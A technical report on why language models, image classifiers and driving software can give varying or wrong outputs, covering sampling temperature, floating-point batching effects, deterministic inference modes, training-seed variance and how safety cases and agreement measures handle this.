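# Non-deterministic and probabilistic AI in medicine and transport: the safety problem and the methods of assurance

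## What varies, what errs, and why safety arguments depend on repeatable behaviour

Medical devices and vehicles increasingly contain software that engineers train on data instead of writing rule by rule. Such software may look for tumours in scans, detect pedestrians in camera images or answer a patient's question in ordinary language. It can pose two different problems for a safety engineer.

Non-determinism means that a system can produce different outputs from the same input. A language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) might warn a patient on warfarin against taking ibuprofen, then omit the warning when asked the same question again. Probabilistic correctness means being right on only some inputs, whether or not the output repeats. An image classifier with frozen parameters always gives the same result for the same scan, but for some patients that result is wrong.

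A system can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Right on every input it is meant to handle | Right on a share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same output on every run** | Medical: an infusion pump's conversion of a keyed-in rate into motor speed. Transport: a railway interlocking, which refuses to set two conflicting routes. | Medical: a frozen classifier that reads chest X-rays. Transport: a frozen pedestrian detector running on stored camera frames. |
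| **Output can differ between runs** | Medical: a radiotherapy dose calculation by random sampling, whose results scatter within a tolerance agreed beforehand. Transport: a randomised path planner whose every route passes an exact collision check. | Medical: a language model that gives triage advice. Transport: a driving system that samples its next manoeuvre from a learned model. |

The pump and the interlocking belong in their cell only if their designers made no mistakes, and designers do make mistakes. The dose calculation and the path planner vary harmlessly. The X-ray classifier is fully repeatable but can still miss a tumour.

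Repeatability has nonetheless mattered to regulators. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples include look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. The AI devices that the agency had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked. A language model with frozen parameters that picks its words partly at random meets only the second condition, because it does not change with use but can give different results for the same input.

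Authors use these terms differently. *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems* (Hu and Prakash, 2024), a preprint sponsored by the company SiMa.ai, divides non-deterministic systems into "probabilistic" models, whose outputs scatter around a mean, and "time-varying" models, whose parameters change after deployment. By that definition, the frozen X-ray classifier would not be probabilistic, although it is wrong about some patients. The preprint's more useful point is that real inputs carry noise, so a system in the field almost never receives exactly the same input twice.

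Engineers therefore distinguish between repeatability, reproducibility and stability. Repeatability means that outputs agree when the software, machine, settings and input are all the same. Reproducibility means that outputs agree under stated different conditions, such as another user, server or hospital. Stability means that the output stays essentially the same after a small and irrelevant change to the input, such as a slightly brighter image or a reworded question. A frozen pedestrian detector can be perfectly repeatable on stored frames but badly unstable on the road, where it detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses the same pedestrian in another a fraction of a second later because a few pixels differ. This looks random to a passenger, but an engineer who replays the stored frames will get the same detections each time.

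### Hazards, failures and the safety case

A wrong output causes harm only when something acts on it. Safety engineers therefore start from the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. Kelly's *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* illustrates the difference between a hazard and an accident with Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in September 1993. The hazard was the aircraft travelling down the runway at about 170 knots without braking. Standing water, a tailwind where the crew expected a crosswind, and an earth wall past the end of the runway turned the hazard into an accident. Kelly estimates that about 12 seconds passed before braking began, when the aircraft was 1,700 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

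The software caused the delay, although it worked as specified. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, gives a simplified version of the rule. Spoilers, the wing panels that help to slow an aircraft on the ground, could deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with its weight on one gear, and the wheel on that side was sliding on water instead of spinning. Neither condition was met, and the pilots had no override. Two of the 70 people on board died.

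This was a systematic failure, one built into the design that recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. If the same aircraft landed in the same way with the same water on the runway, the spoilers would stay shut again. A random failure occurs by chance over time, as when a hardware part wears out. Engineers describe it by a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile, case or demand.

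Hawkins and colleagues recount an incident that involved both kinds of failure. In August 2005 the crew of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth faced false alerts and dangerous autopilot behaviour. An accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. Then the back-up accelerometer failed too. Both were random hardware failures. The systematic failure was in how the software stored faults. After a shutdown and restart, it no longer registered the first accelerometer as faulty, so it started using it again when the back-up failed. The flaw had been in the design for years without effect because it mattered only under a combination of events that nobody had tested.

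Engineers can quantify random failures, but mostly not systematic ones. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) observe in *Software safety* that engineers typically specify the integrity of a whole safety-critical system quantitatively, for example as failure rates. But software does not wear out, so many standards instead set integrity or assurance levels for its contribution to the risk. A higher level requires developers to gather more evidence and work more rigorously.

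Failures of learned components can have both systematic and random features. When a frozen classifier misreads a certain kind of scan, the failure is systematic, because the same scan will always produce the same misreading. Yet nobody can list the triggering conditions in advance, and patients with such scans arrive unpredictably, so to the clinic the failures look random, with a rate per case. A non-deterministic component's tendency to give a dangerous answer is part of its design, but whether it gives that answer on a given run is chance. It is reasonable to describe either component by a failure rate, provided that everyone remembers what the rate depends on. A classifier's rate depends on which patients are scanned, rather than on load and age as a bolt's does.

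All of this feeds into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the general form, called an assurance case, as a hierarchy of claims with one claim about the whole system at the top. Each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence such as measurements and test results. Because the argument is made for a stated use, a safety case for a sepsis alarm on an adult ward gives little assurance about the same alarm on a children's ward.

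### How engineers assure conventional software

A small example illustrates the classical method. Hawkins and colleagues cite FDA records of "key bounce" in infusion pumps, a fault in which the software reads one keystroke as several and turns a rate of 10 mL per hour into 100. Suppose a manufacturer wants to rule this out.

The engineers begin with the hazard, delivery of a drug faster than the clinician ordered, and ask how software could contribute to it. They write a requirement that one press of a key shall enter one digit, then refine it into something a programmer can implement, such as that the software shall ignore any second contact within 50 milliseconds of the first. A programmer writes the code. A tester simulates a press with a bounce after 20 milliseconds and compares the display with a fixed expected result, here "10". Records link hazard, requirement, code and test in both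 directions, which engineers call traceability, so that an assessor can start from any of them and find the others. Engineers often draw the process as a letter V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left arm and the tests for each level of requirements running back up the right.

After any later change to the software, the manufacturer reruns the old tests as regression tests. If a test that passed before the change now fails, and the test bench is the same, the software change caused the failure.

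Hawkins and colleagues distil the standards for aircraft, railway, car and general industrial software into principles that they consider applicable in every domain. Developers must define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements as they add detail, satisfy them, and identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour the requirements don't cover. A further principle, numbered "4+1" because it applies across the other four, is that confidence in meeting them should match the software's contribution to risk. The Warsaw landing involved a breach of the second principle. The high-level requirement (no air braking until the aircraft is on the ground) was sound, but its intent was lost when it was translated into thresholds for load and speed.

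Safety arguments assume repeatable behaviour. A one-second test of the pump's keypad is evidence about every later press under the same conditions, because the software will do the same thing again. If the software might behave differently next time, the tester has learned only what happened once. Conventional programs can vary too, for example when several processes compete for time on one chip, but engineers go to some trouble to design such variation out of safety-critical functions.

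The classical method is imperfect. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA recorded 87 recalls of infusion pumps and over 56,000 reports of problems with their use, and it traced some of the problems to software defects. The method has also never relied on testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the failure rates people expect of aircraft are too low for any feasible amount of testing to establish by itself. Assurance also requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, which gives independent reason to think that few faults are present. They consider that understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and cannot work it out by inspecting the resulting system. AI therefore weakens both the understanding and the repeatable testing that the classical method depends on.

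### What stops working

Take a question to a medical chatbot that draws a dangerous answer on 2% of runs. A tester who asks it once sees an acceptable answer 98% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For ten runs this comes to 82%, so a tester who asks this dangerous question ten times will usually get ten safe answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once, the tester needs 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This means *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3, or 149 whole runs. With conventional software, one run would have been enough. If a thousand patients ask the chatbot this question, about 20 of them will receive the dangerous answer.

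Even 149 runs without a dangerous answer show only that, if the true rate of dangerous answers were 2% or more, such a result would occur less than 5% of the time. The same assurance for a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 runs. The calculation also assumes that the marker recognises every dangerous answer and that the runs are independent. If a server stores its first reply and resends it, all 149 runs provide only one independent result.

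The X-ray classifier must be tested on many patients, because running it repeatedly on one patient's scan reveals no more than running it once. If it is wrong on 2% of patients, running it once on each of 149 patients, drawn at random from those it will serve, gives a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs of a system whose output varies, but the sample is of patients rather than runs. A chatbot that both varies and makes errors must be tested on many questions, with many runs of each, and testing budgets seldom cover that.

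The same 2% rate makes it hard to investigate an accident. Suppose the chatbot's answer injured someone and the manufacturer replays the question. One replay has a 2% chance of reproducing the dangerous answer, and ten replays have an 18% chance of reproducing it at least once. A replay that gives a safe answer therefore proves very little, though a manufacturer under pressure may be tempted to present it as proof that the chatbot was not at fault. Investigators of the Warsaw and Perth failures could trace each one to a software rule that would act the same way again. With a non-deterministic component, the record made at the time may be the only evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging, usually an auxiliary function, may count as critical for this reason, and they point to the difficulty of conclusively demonstrating failures in Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system.

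Regression tests also become much less informative. Suppose the manufacturer asks the question ten times before an update and ten times after it, and a version fails if any of its answers is dangerous. If the update leaves the rate of dangerous answers at 2%, the old version will pass and the new one fail in about 15% of such comparisons, wrongly suggesting that the update introduced a fault. If the update doubles the rate to 4%, the new version will still pass all ten runs 66% of the time. Telling 2% from 4% reliably takes roughly 1,140 runs of each version, by the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). With a repeatable classifier, engineers can run both versions on the same stored scans and list exactly which verdicts changed. They still need sampling to estimate whether the update will correct more verdicts than it makes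 wrong among future patients.

Fallibility also makes requirements harder to write. The requirement "one press enters one digit" covers every press, but no one can write a rule in terms of pixels that identifies every pedestrian, including a child in a raincoat half hidden by a parked van at dusk. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write such a rule, and they supply examples instead. They also replace "shall detect every pedestrian" with an acceptance criterion, a threshold fixed before testing that the evidence must meet, such as a minimum share of pedestrians detected at a given distance.

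The share of cases a system gets right depends on which cases it meets. For an automated vehicle, engineers state an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and light. A test result applies at best to those conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training or testing. It can invalidate a good test result even when the software hasn't changed, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A component that reports its own confidence gives some protection if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the cases it marks as 90% certain should turn out correct. The designer can then provide for abstention, in which the component withholds its output and passes the case to a person or a fallback.

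### The problem as engineers have stated it

For automated vehicles, the early formulation came from Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They examined the problems that arise when a developer applies the V-shaped process to a fully autonomous car. One problem, according to their slides, is that "Nondeterministic algorithms yield non-repeatable tests". Another is that requirements and high-level design are implicit in the training data, so little is written down for the left side of the V. The car industry's method of grading hazards also includes "controllability", the driver's ability to avert harm, which has no obvious value when there is no driver.

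They proposed leaving the autonomy algorithms largely uncertified and relying instead on a runtime monitor for assurance. This is a separate component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback, and developers would build it using conventional high-integrity methods. The complex algorithms could then vary and err, as long as the simple monitor caught the errors. They judged that existing software safety practice could be extended to this architecture, but that certifying the algorithms themselves remained a significant challenge.

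Koopman returned to this problem in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), asking whether a vehicle that passes its test did so for the right reason or by luck. Randomised path planning is non-deterministic by nature, so a vehicle that uses it can pass by chance, as in the 2% example. Other algorithms are brittle and fail dramatically after subtle changes in the data. A brittle detector that passes does so because the test input happened to suit it, and repeating the identical test will never reveal the brittleness.

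Simon Burton of the University of York describes the difficulty more broadly than the 2016 paper did. The abstract of his two-part talk for the Safety Critical Systems Club's 2026 London seminar, *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*, names ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft software and the general industrial standard IEC 61508. He says all three rely on breaking down explicit requirements, on traceability through the V-model, and on the assumption that developers can design deterministic behaviour into software and validate it against explicit specifications. When these standards are applied to learned components in an open world, he argues, they leave a "semantic gap" between the high-level safety goal and the requirements that can be set for the component, as well as unquantified uncertainty and statistical testing that does not scale.

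This strain affects some of the principles of Hawkins and colleagues more than others. Identifying hazards changes least, because an overdose is the same hazard whether a rule or a neural network caused it. Even so, the analyst needs a longer list of possible failures. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the customary prompts ("what if this output is late, wrong or absent?") may need additions such as "is a lie" or "is biased". Preserving intent during refinement becomes hardest. A designer can turn "do not hit pedestrians" into a requirement on the detector, but below that requirement there are only training examples and learned numbers, with no line of code to trace back to it. Whether a requirement is satisfied becomes an estimated rate rather than a yes or no. For the 777, searching for unforeseen hazardous behaviour would have meant thinking through what a restart does to a list of faulty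 sensors, but a neural network has no comparable design to examine. Matching confidence to risk remains good advice but takes much more work to follow.

Burton proposes extending the safety argument to cover the learned component. He calls for safety claims that take account of ethics and context, explicit models of the world in place of static lists of operating conditions, arguments that include an active search for reasons for doubt, and monitoring that keeps the safety case up to date throughout the system's life. The abstract reports no trial of this programme of work. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, claim only that such extensions, combined in one framework, may go some way towards reducing the gaps.

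Bloomfield and Rushby's view is closer to Koopman and Wagner's. They would place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. They also raise a serious objection to this approach. A guard on a self-driving car must locate the other vehicles, which is hard to do without machine learning.

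## Why the same input can produce different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, called the decoder, uses these scores to choose the next token and adds it to the text. The decoder usually chooses partly at random, which is the best-known source of non-determinism.

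### Sampling and temperature

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic of that choice. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the developer sets. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring token.

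Suppose a model has read an emergency department patient's notes and its next token will be "admit" or "discharge". It gives "admit" a score of 2.00 and "discharge" 1.95, and every other token scores too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "admit" is e^2.00 ÷ (e^2.00 + e^1.95), or 51.2%, so the same notes would produce "discharge" almost half the time. The table compares this case with a clear-cut one.

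| Temperature | Chance of "admit", borderline patient (scores 2.00 and 1.95) | Chance of "admit", clear-cut patient (scores 3.00 and 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the clear-cut patient gets practically the same answer every time, while the borderline patient still gets "discharge" on 38% of runs. A developer who tests a low temperature only on easy cases could wrongly conclude that it has removed the variation. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, restrict the draw to the most probable tokens, but this doesn't remove the variation for the borderline patient either, because both words are among those tokens.

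To sample a token, the decoder takes a number between 0 and 1 and picks "admit" if the number is below 0.512. The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, and a starting value called the seed determines the generator's whole sequence. With the same seed, scores and number of earlier draws, the decoder picks the same token. A sampled output can therefore be repeated exactly if someone fixes the seed and nothing else changes.

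One token can also change everything after it, because the model scores each new token based on the text so far. After "admit" it will probably give reasons for admission, and after "discharge" reasons for sending the patient home. In either case, the text may not show how close the choice between the two words was.

The effect can spread further in an agent, a system in which the model's output triggers actions such as searching a database or sending a message. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that checks the account on one run and escalates the complaint on another. The data an agent reads can also change between runs. If a hospital's AI assistant looks up the patient's record before answering, a blood result that arrives between two runs changes the text the model receives, even if the clinician types the same question and the random seed is fixed.

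### Why temperature zero is not enough

Putting T = 0 into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). With no random draw, the borderline patient should get "admit" every time. In practice, the outputs of hosted models still vary at temperature zero because of the way computers add numbers.

Machine-learning software mostly uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, illustrates the consequence with two sums that ought to be equal:

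(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first sum, the computer adds 0.1 to it but can't store enough digits to record so small an addition, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In another example from the post, eight numbers whose true total is zero are added in many random orders, which gives 102 different answers, all tiny.

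A language model computes its scores from very long sums of rounded numbers, so the order of addition affects them. That order changes because the server's workload changes. Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) on which models run, reasoning that their many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU with the same data gives bit-for-bit the same result, and the operations a language model needs to generate text don't depend on which core finishes first.

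To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and add their subtotals at the end. This can change the result because of rounding. For example, 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is exactly 1012, but on a machine that keeps three significant digits, one core adding from left to right rounds 1004 to 1000 at each step and finishes with 1000. Two cores that each add a pair of the numbers get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010.

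The advice a patient gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server as a whole may be deterministic, in that the same complete set of requests would produce the same answers. But no user sees or controls the other requests, so to each user the server is non-deterministic. Mixture-of-experts models can depend on other users' requests more directly. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, which have limited capacity, so the sub-networks that handle one user's token can depend on what other users have sent (*DiFR*, 2025).

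Rounding differences are usually too small to change which token scores highest, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probability. For example, rounding is more likely to change the order of "admit" and "discharge" if their probabilities differ by 0.0001 than if they differ by 0.05. Greedy decoding selects the highest-scoring token however narrow the margin, so its output doesn't show when the choice was nearly a tie.

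Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

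Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern over many prompts. They ran 350 requests through a smaller model one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling about six requests a second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, though, soon almost no tokens matched at the same position.

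Neither experiment shows how often the meaning changed. Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the Feynman texts is harmless, and 80 distinct texts may contain far fewer distinct claims. Some evidence suggests that substance can vary too. Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli (2026), in *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*, asked models to combine diagrams of the causes of obesity and of suicide, and scored the results. Depending on the method of combination, the models' own randomness accounted for up to 96% of the variation in the scores, and greedy decoding did not remove the problem. The 96% is the worst case, and the task was a research exercise rather than patient care. They also found that earlier studies in their field either left the temperature at its default or set it to zero in the hope of repeatable results,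 and either ran each prompt once or did not show that they had repeated it often enough.

### Forcing a model to repeat itself

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. Suppose the calculation includes a sum over 1,000 items. An ordinary kernel might split it into four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy, then use a different number of parts when the load changes. The rewritten kernel always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 items in a last part, so the split depends on the length of the text and not on the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

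The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the usual software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved kernel took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the usual software.

Developers of the main open-source programs for running language models quickly adopted the idea. One of these programs, SGLang, had a deterministic mode within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode caused an average slowdown of 34% with two of its three attention back ends (the code for one central step of the calculation). The slowdown reached 55% with the third. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one in each set.

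The new mode also gives repeatable outputs at temperatures above zero. It computes a noise value for each token from the user's seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the right distribution, this method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, but the same input and seed always produce the same pick.

An average slowdown understates the effect on a shared server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests in progress. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. They propose letting the server generate text at full speed, then recomputing short stretches of it in a fixed order. If a token doesn't match, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. Requests that don't need repeatability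 skip this check. In their tests, more than half of the requests needed no correction.

By 2026 deterministic modes were widely available but unfinished. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for vLLM, another popular open-source program, still labels the feature as beta, lists the hardware and models on which it has passed tests, and warns that it may reduce performance. In 2025 LMSYS recommended SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, but SGLang's documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, now also lists production use as a benefit.

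That may be optimistic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both programs, vLLM and SGLang, by varying conditions that should make no difference, such as the other requests in the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server reads a long prompt, and whether it reuses stored work from an earlier request. They then compared the scores bit by bit. On the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. SGLang's did too with one back end, but with another it matched only 3 of 384 pairs in a test that compared scores computed while writing an answer with the same scores computed while reading it back.

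Both programs failed some comparisons of every type on Gemma 3 4B, whichever back end they used. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so the list seems worth following. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues do not call every mismatch a bug.

One text-generation program comes with a machine-checked proof that its scores do not depend on load or stored work. The proof for the main engine is about 65,000 lines long and covers some 14,000 lines of code. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons over seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either program's normal mode, and it runs on only one GPU. The guarantee holds only while the model, numerical format, software versions and type of hardware stay the same.

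A hospital that runs an open model on its own server can choose one of these modes if it accepts slower responses, but a hospital that uses a hosted service is limited to what the supplier offers.

### When the model itself changes

The supplier of a hosted service may also replace the model without changing its name. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among the causes of variation that fixing a seed usually cannot remove in a managed service, and Flandre and colleagues found significant differences between versions of the same supplier's models. Because the hospital is then using a different system, this is a failure of reproducibility rather than repeatability, but the two look the same to a clinician who asks the same question on Monday and again on Friday. The hospital can tell them apart only if it records the exact version with every answer or regularly reruns a fixed set of questions,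 and even then it learns of the change after it has happened.

Training twice on the same data with the same code can also produce two different models, because training starts from random numbers and usually presents the examples in random order. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of a network for each of 20 combinations of medical image dataset and network design, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best copy in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

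The 50% figure counts an image as disputed if even one copy dissents, so two copies picked at random would disagree much less often. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, for well-calibrated groups of models, two independently trained copies disagree about as often as one copy is wrong. Accuracies that are "statistically indistinguishable" are also not necessarily equal. In one breast ultrasound group, the measured accuracies differed by up to 16%, and the test could not rule out chance as the explanation.

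Average performance can shift noticeably with the seed. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a program that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Across five seeds, its accuracy ranged from 82.6% to 89.5%, and the share of positive samples it detected ranged from 79.6% to 88.5%.

Once frozen, each of these models is as repeatable as any other classifier. With enough effort, developers can also make training repeatable. LMSYS, for example, reports two training runs with identical curves. Repeatable training lets a manufacturer rebuild the model it tested, but it doesn't provide a medical reason to choose one random seed over another, even though some patients' diagnoses depend on that choice.

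### Noise and timing in vehicles

Sensor noise is one reason a pedestrian detector can look random on the road. A camera's pixel values fluctuate slightly even when nothing in the scene moves. If the detector reports a pedestrian only when its confidence is at least 0.50, noise could lower that confidence from 0.51 to 0.49, and the detector would stop reporting the pedestrian.

The vehicle's software can also respond differently to identical sensor data, because dozens of programs run at once and exchange messages. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) examines a standard software platform for cars, intended to support safety-critical and possibly autonomous functions. Its programs run as threads, which share the processor and can interleave differently on each run. The platform also leaves the order in which a program handles incoming messages undefined, and the time a message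 takes to arrive is unpredictable. For example, two components might request speeds of 50 and 30 km/h at almost the same moment. If the receiving program applies whichever request it handles last, the car's target speed can differ between runs. The platform offers a way to make the threads within a component behave predictably, but it does not control the order or delay of messages between components.

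Small delays matter because the car is moving. Suppose a laser scanner measures distances ten times a second. If one measurement arrives just too late, the program that combines scanner and camera data may have to use the previous one, which is a tenth of a second old. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres in that time.

Planners can also add randomness. Some generate candidate paths at random and keep the best one that passes their checks, while others draw a manoeuvre from a learned distribution, much as a decoder draws a token. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the algorithm from variability in the machinery that executes it. Fixing the seed makes the algorithm's random choices repeatable, but the execution may still vary, and the two can interact. A planner with 50 milliseconds to search might try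 100 paths on one run and 90 on the next because another program was using the processor. Even with the same seed, the second run would miss a good path found on the 95th attempt.

A driving simulator can give a simulated car exactly the same inputs in every run and still produce different results. Many simulators use video-game engines, which were not built for exact repetition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) describes how an unexpected new thread can delay the engine, so that it performs fewer physics updates in a given stretch of the simulation. Remedies include fixing the time step, the random seeds and the engine's set-up, and controlling which other programs use the machine.

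CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, can behave differently across runs of the same configuration, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). A study by Osikowicz and colleagues, cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), judged a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA potentially flaky, meaning that a test may pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. An engineer who cannot reproduce a simulated collision therefore has to consider the simulator as a possible cause, as well as the car.

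### What exact repetition is good for

Exact repetition restores much of what the classical method loses to non-determinism. If the chatbot that gives a dangerous answer on 2% of runs were deterministic, and the manufacturer had kept the complete input, the model version, the seed and a record of the hardware and software, engineers could reproduce the answer on the first replay. They could then change one thing at a time until the answer changed, as they would when debugging any other program.

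Regression tests also become informative again. But even a harmless update may change the wording of nearly every answer, and someone has to decide which changes matter.

Fixing the seed does not by itself reduce the expected number of dangerous answers, but it makes them easier to find in testing. Suppose the manufacturer picks one seed at random and uses it for every patient. For one exact wording of the question, there is a 98% chance that every patient gets an acceptable answer and a 2% chance that every patient gets the dangerous one. Among a thousand patients who use that wording, the expected number who receive the dangerous answer is still 20. However, one test run now shows which answer the seed produces, so the manufacturer can fix the problem before release. The test covers only that wording, though. Patients will phrase the question in hundreds of ways, and some of the other wordings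 may still produce the dangerous answer.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's output. Flandre and colleagues cite an experiment by Macilenti and colleagues, who gave a model seven versions of a prompt for matching concepts. The model found between 52% and 92% of the true matches, depending on the version. Making the model deterministic would make the result for each version repeatable, but the results would still differ between versions.

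Small changes can also reverse an image classifier's answer. Any classifier that answers yes or no has a boundary between the images it accepts and those it rejects, and changing a few pixels is enough to move an image across the boundary if it is already close enough. Making the classifier deterministic keeps the boundary fixed, but patients' scans near it remain just as sensitive to small changes.

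A system that always gives the same output can hide how close a case is. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs on the borderline emergency patient would split almost evenly between "admit" and "discharge", which would show a clinician that the decision is close. A deterministic system would give "admit" every time, just as it does for the clear-cut patient.

A system that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a program that ignored every prompt and always returned the same meaningless token would fully meet their definition of determinism. A more realistic worry is a plausible error that never changes. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies of a network misclassified in the same way. If a hospital used one of those copies, running such a scan through it again, or having the manufacturer retrain the network with a new seed, would probably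 produce the same wrong diagnosis.

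## How much outputs vary in clinical and driving tests

Researchers measure how much a system's outputs vary by giving it the same case several times and comparing the results. They compare results in different ways, so two studies can report very different figures for similar behaviour.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether each of four patients should restart a blood thinner before going home, and repeats each question five times. The table shows invented answers.

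| Patient | Answers in five runs | Runs giving the commonest answer | Pairs of runs that agree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 "restart" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 5 "restart" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 4 "restart", 1 "wait" | 80% | 60% | 0.72 |
| D | 3 "restart", 2 "wait" | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| Average | | 85% | 75% | 0.42 |

The simplest measures of consistency count identical answers. One is the share of runs that give the most common answer, which for patient D is three out of five, or 60%. Another is the share of pairs of runs that match. Patient D's five runs form ten pairs, of which four match, or 40%. A stricter measure is the share of patients for whom every run agrees, which is two out of four. Across all twenty answers, the three measures give 85%, 75% and 50% respectively.

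Entropy describes how widely the answers spread over the options:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that give answer k. Entropy is zero when every run gives the same answer. With two possible answers, it peaks at 1 bit when the runs split evenly. Unlike the share of the most common answer, entropy also depends on how the other runs are split. If patient D's two minority runs had given different answers from each other, the most common answer would still have 60%, but the entropy would rise from 0.97 to 1.37 bits.

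Some agreement would occur by luck, especially when one answer dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two runs:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two runs were unrelated but each kept its overall mix of answers. Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of runs, and for numerical scores as well as categories:

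α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

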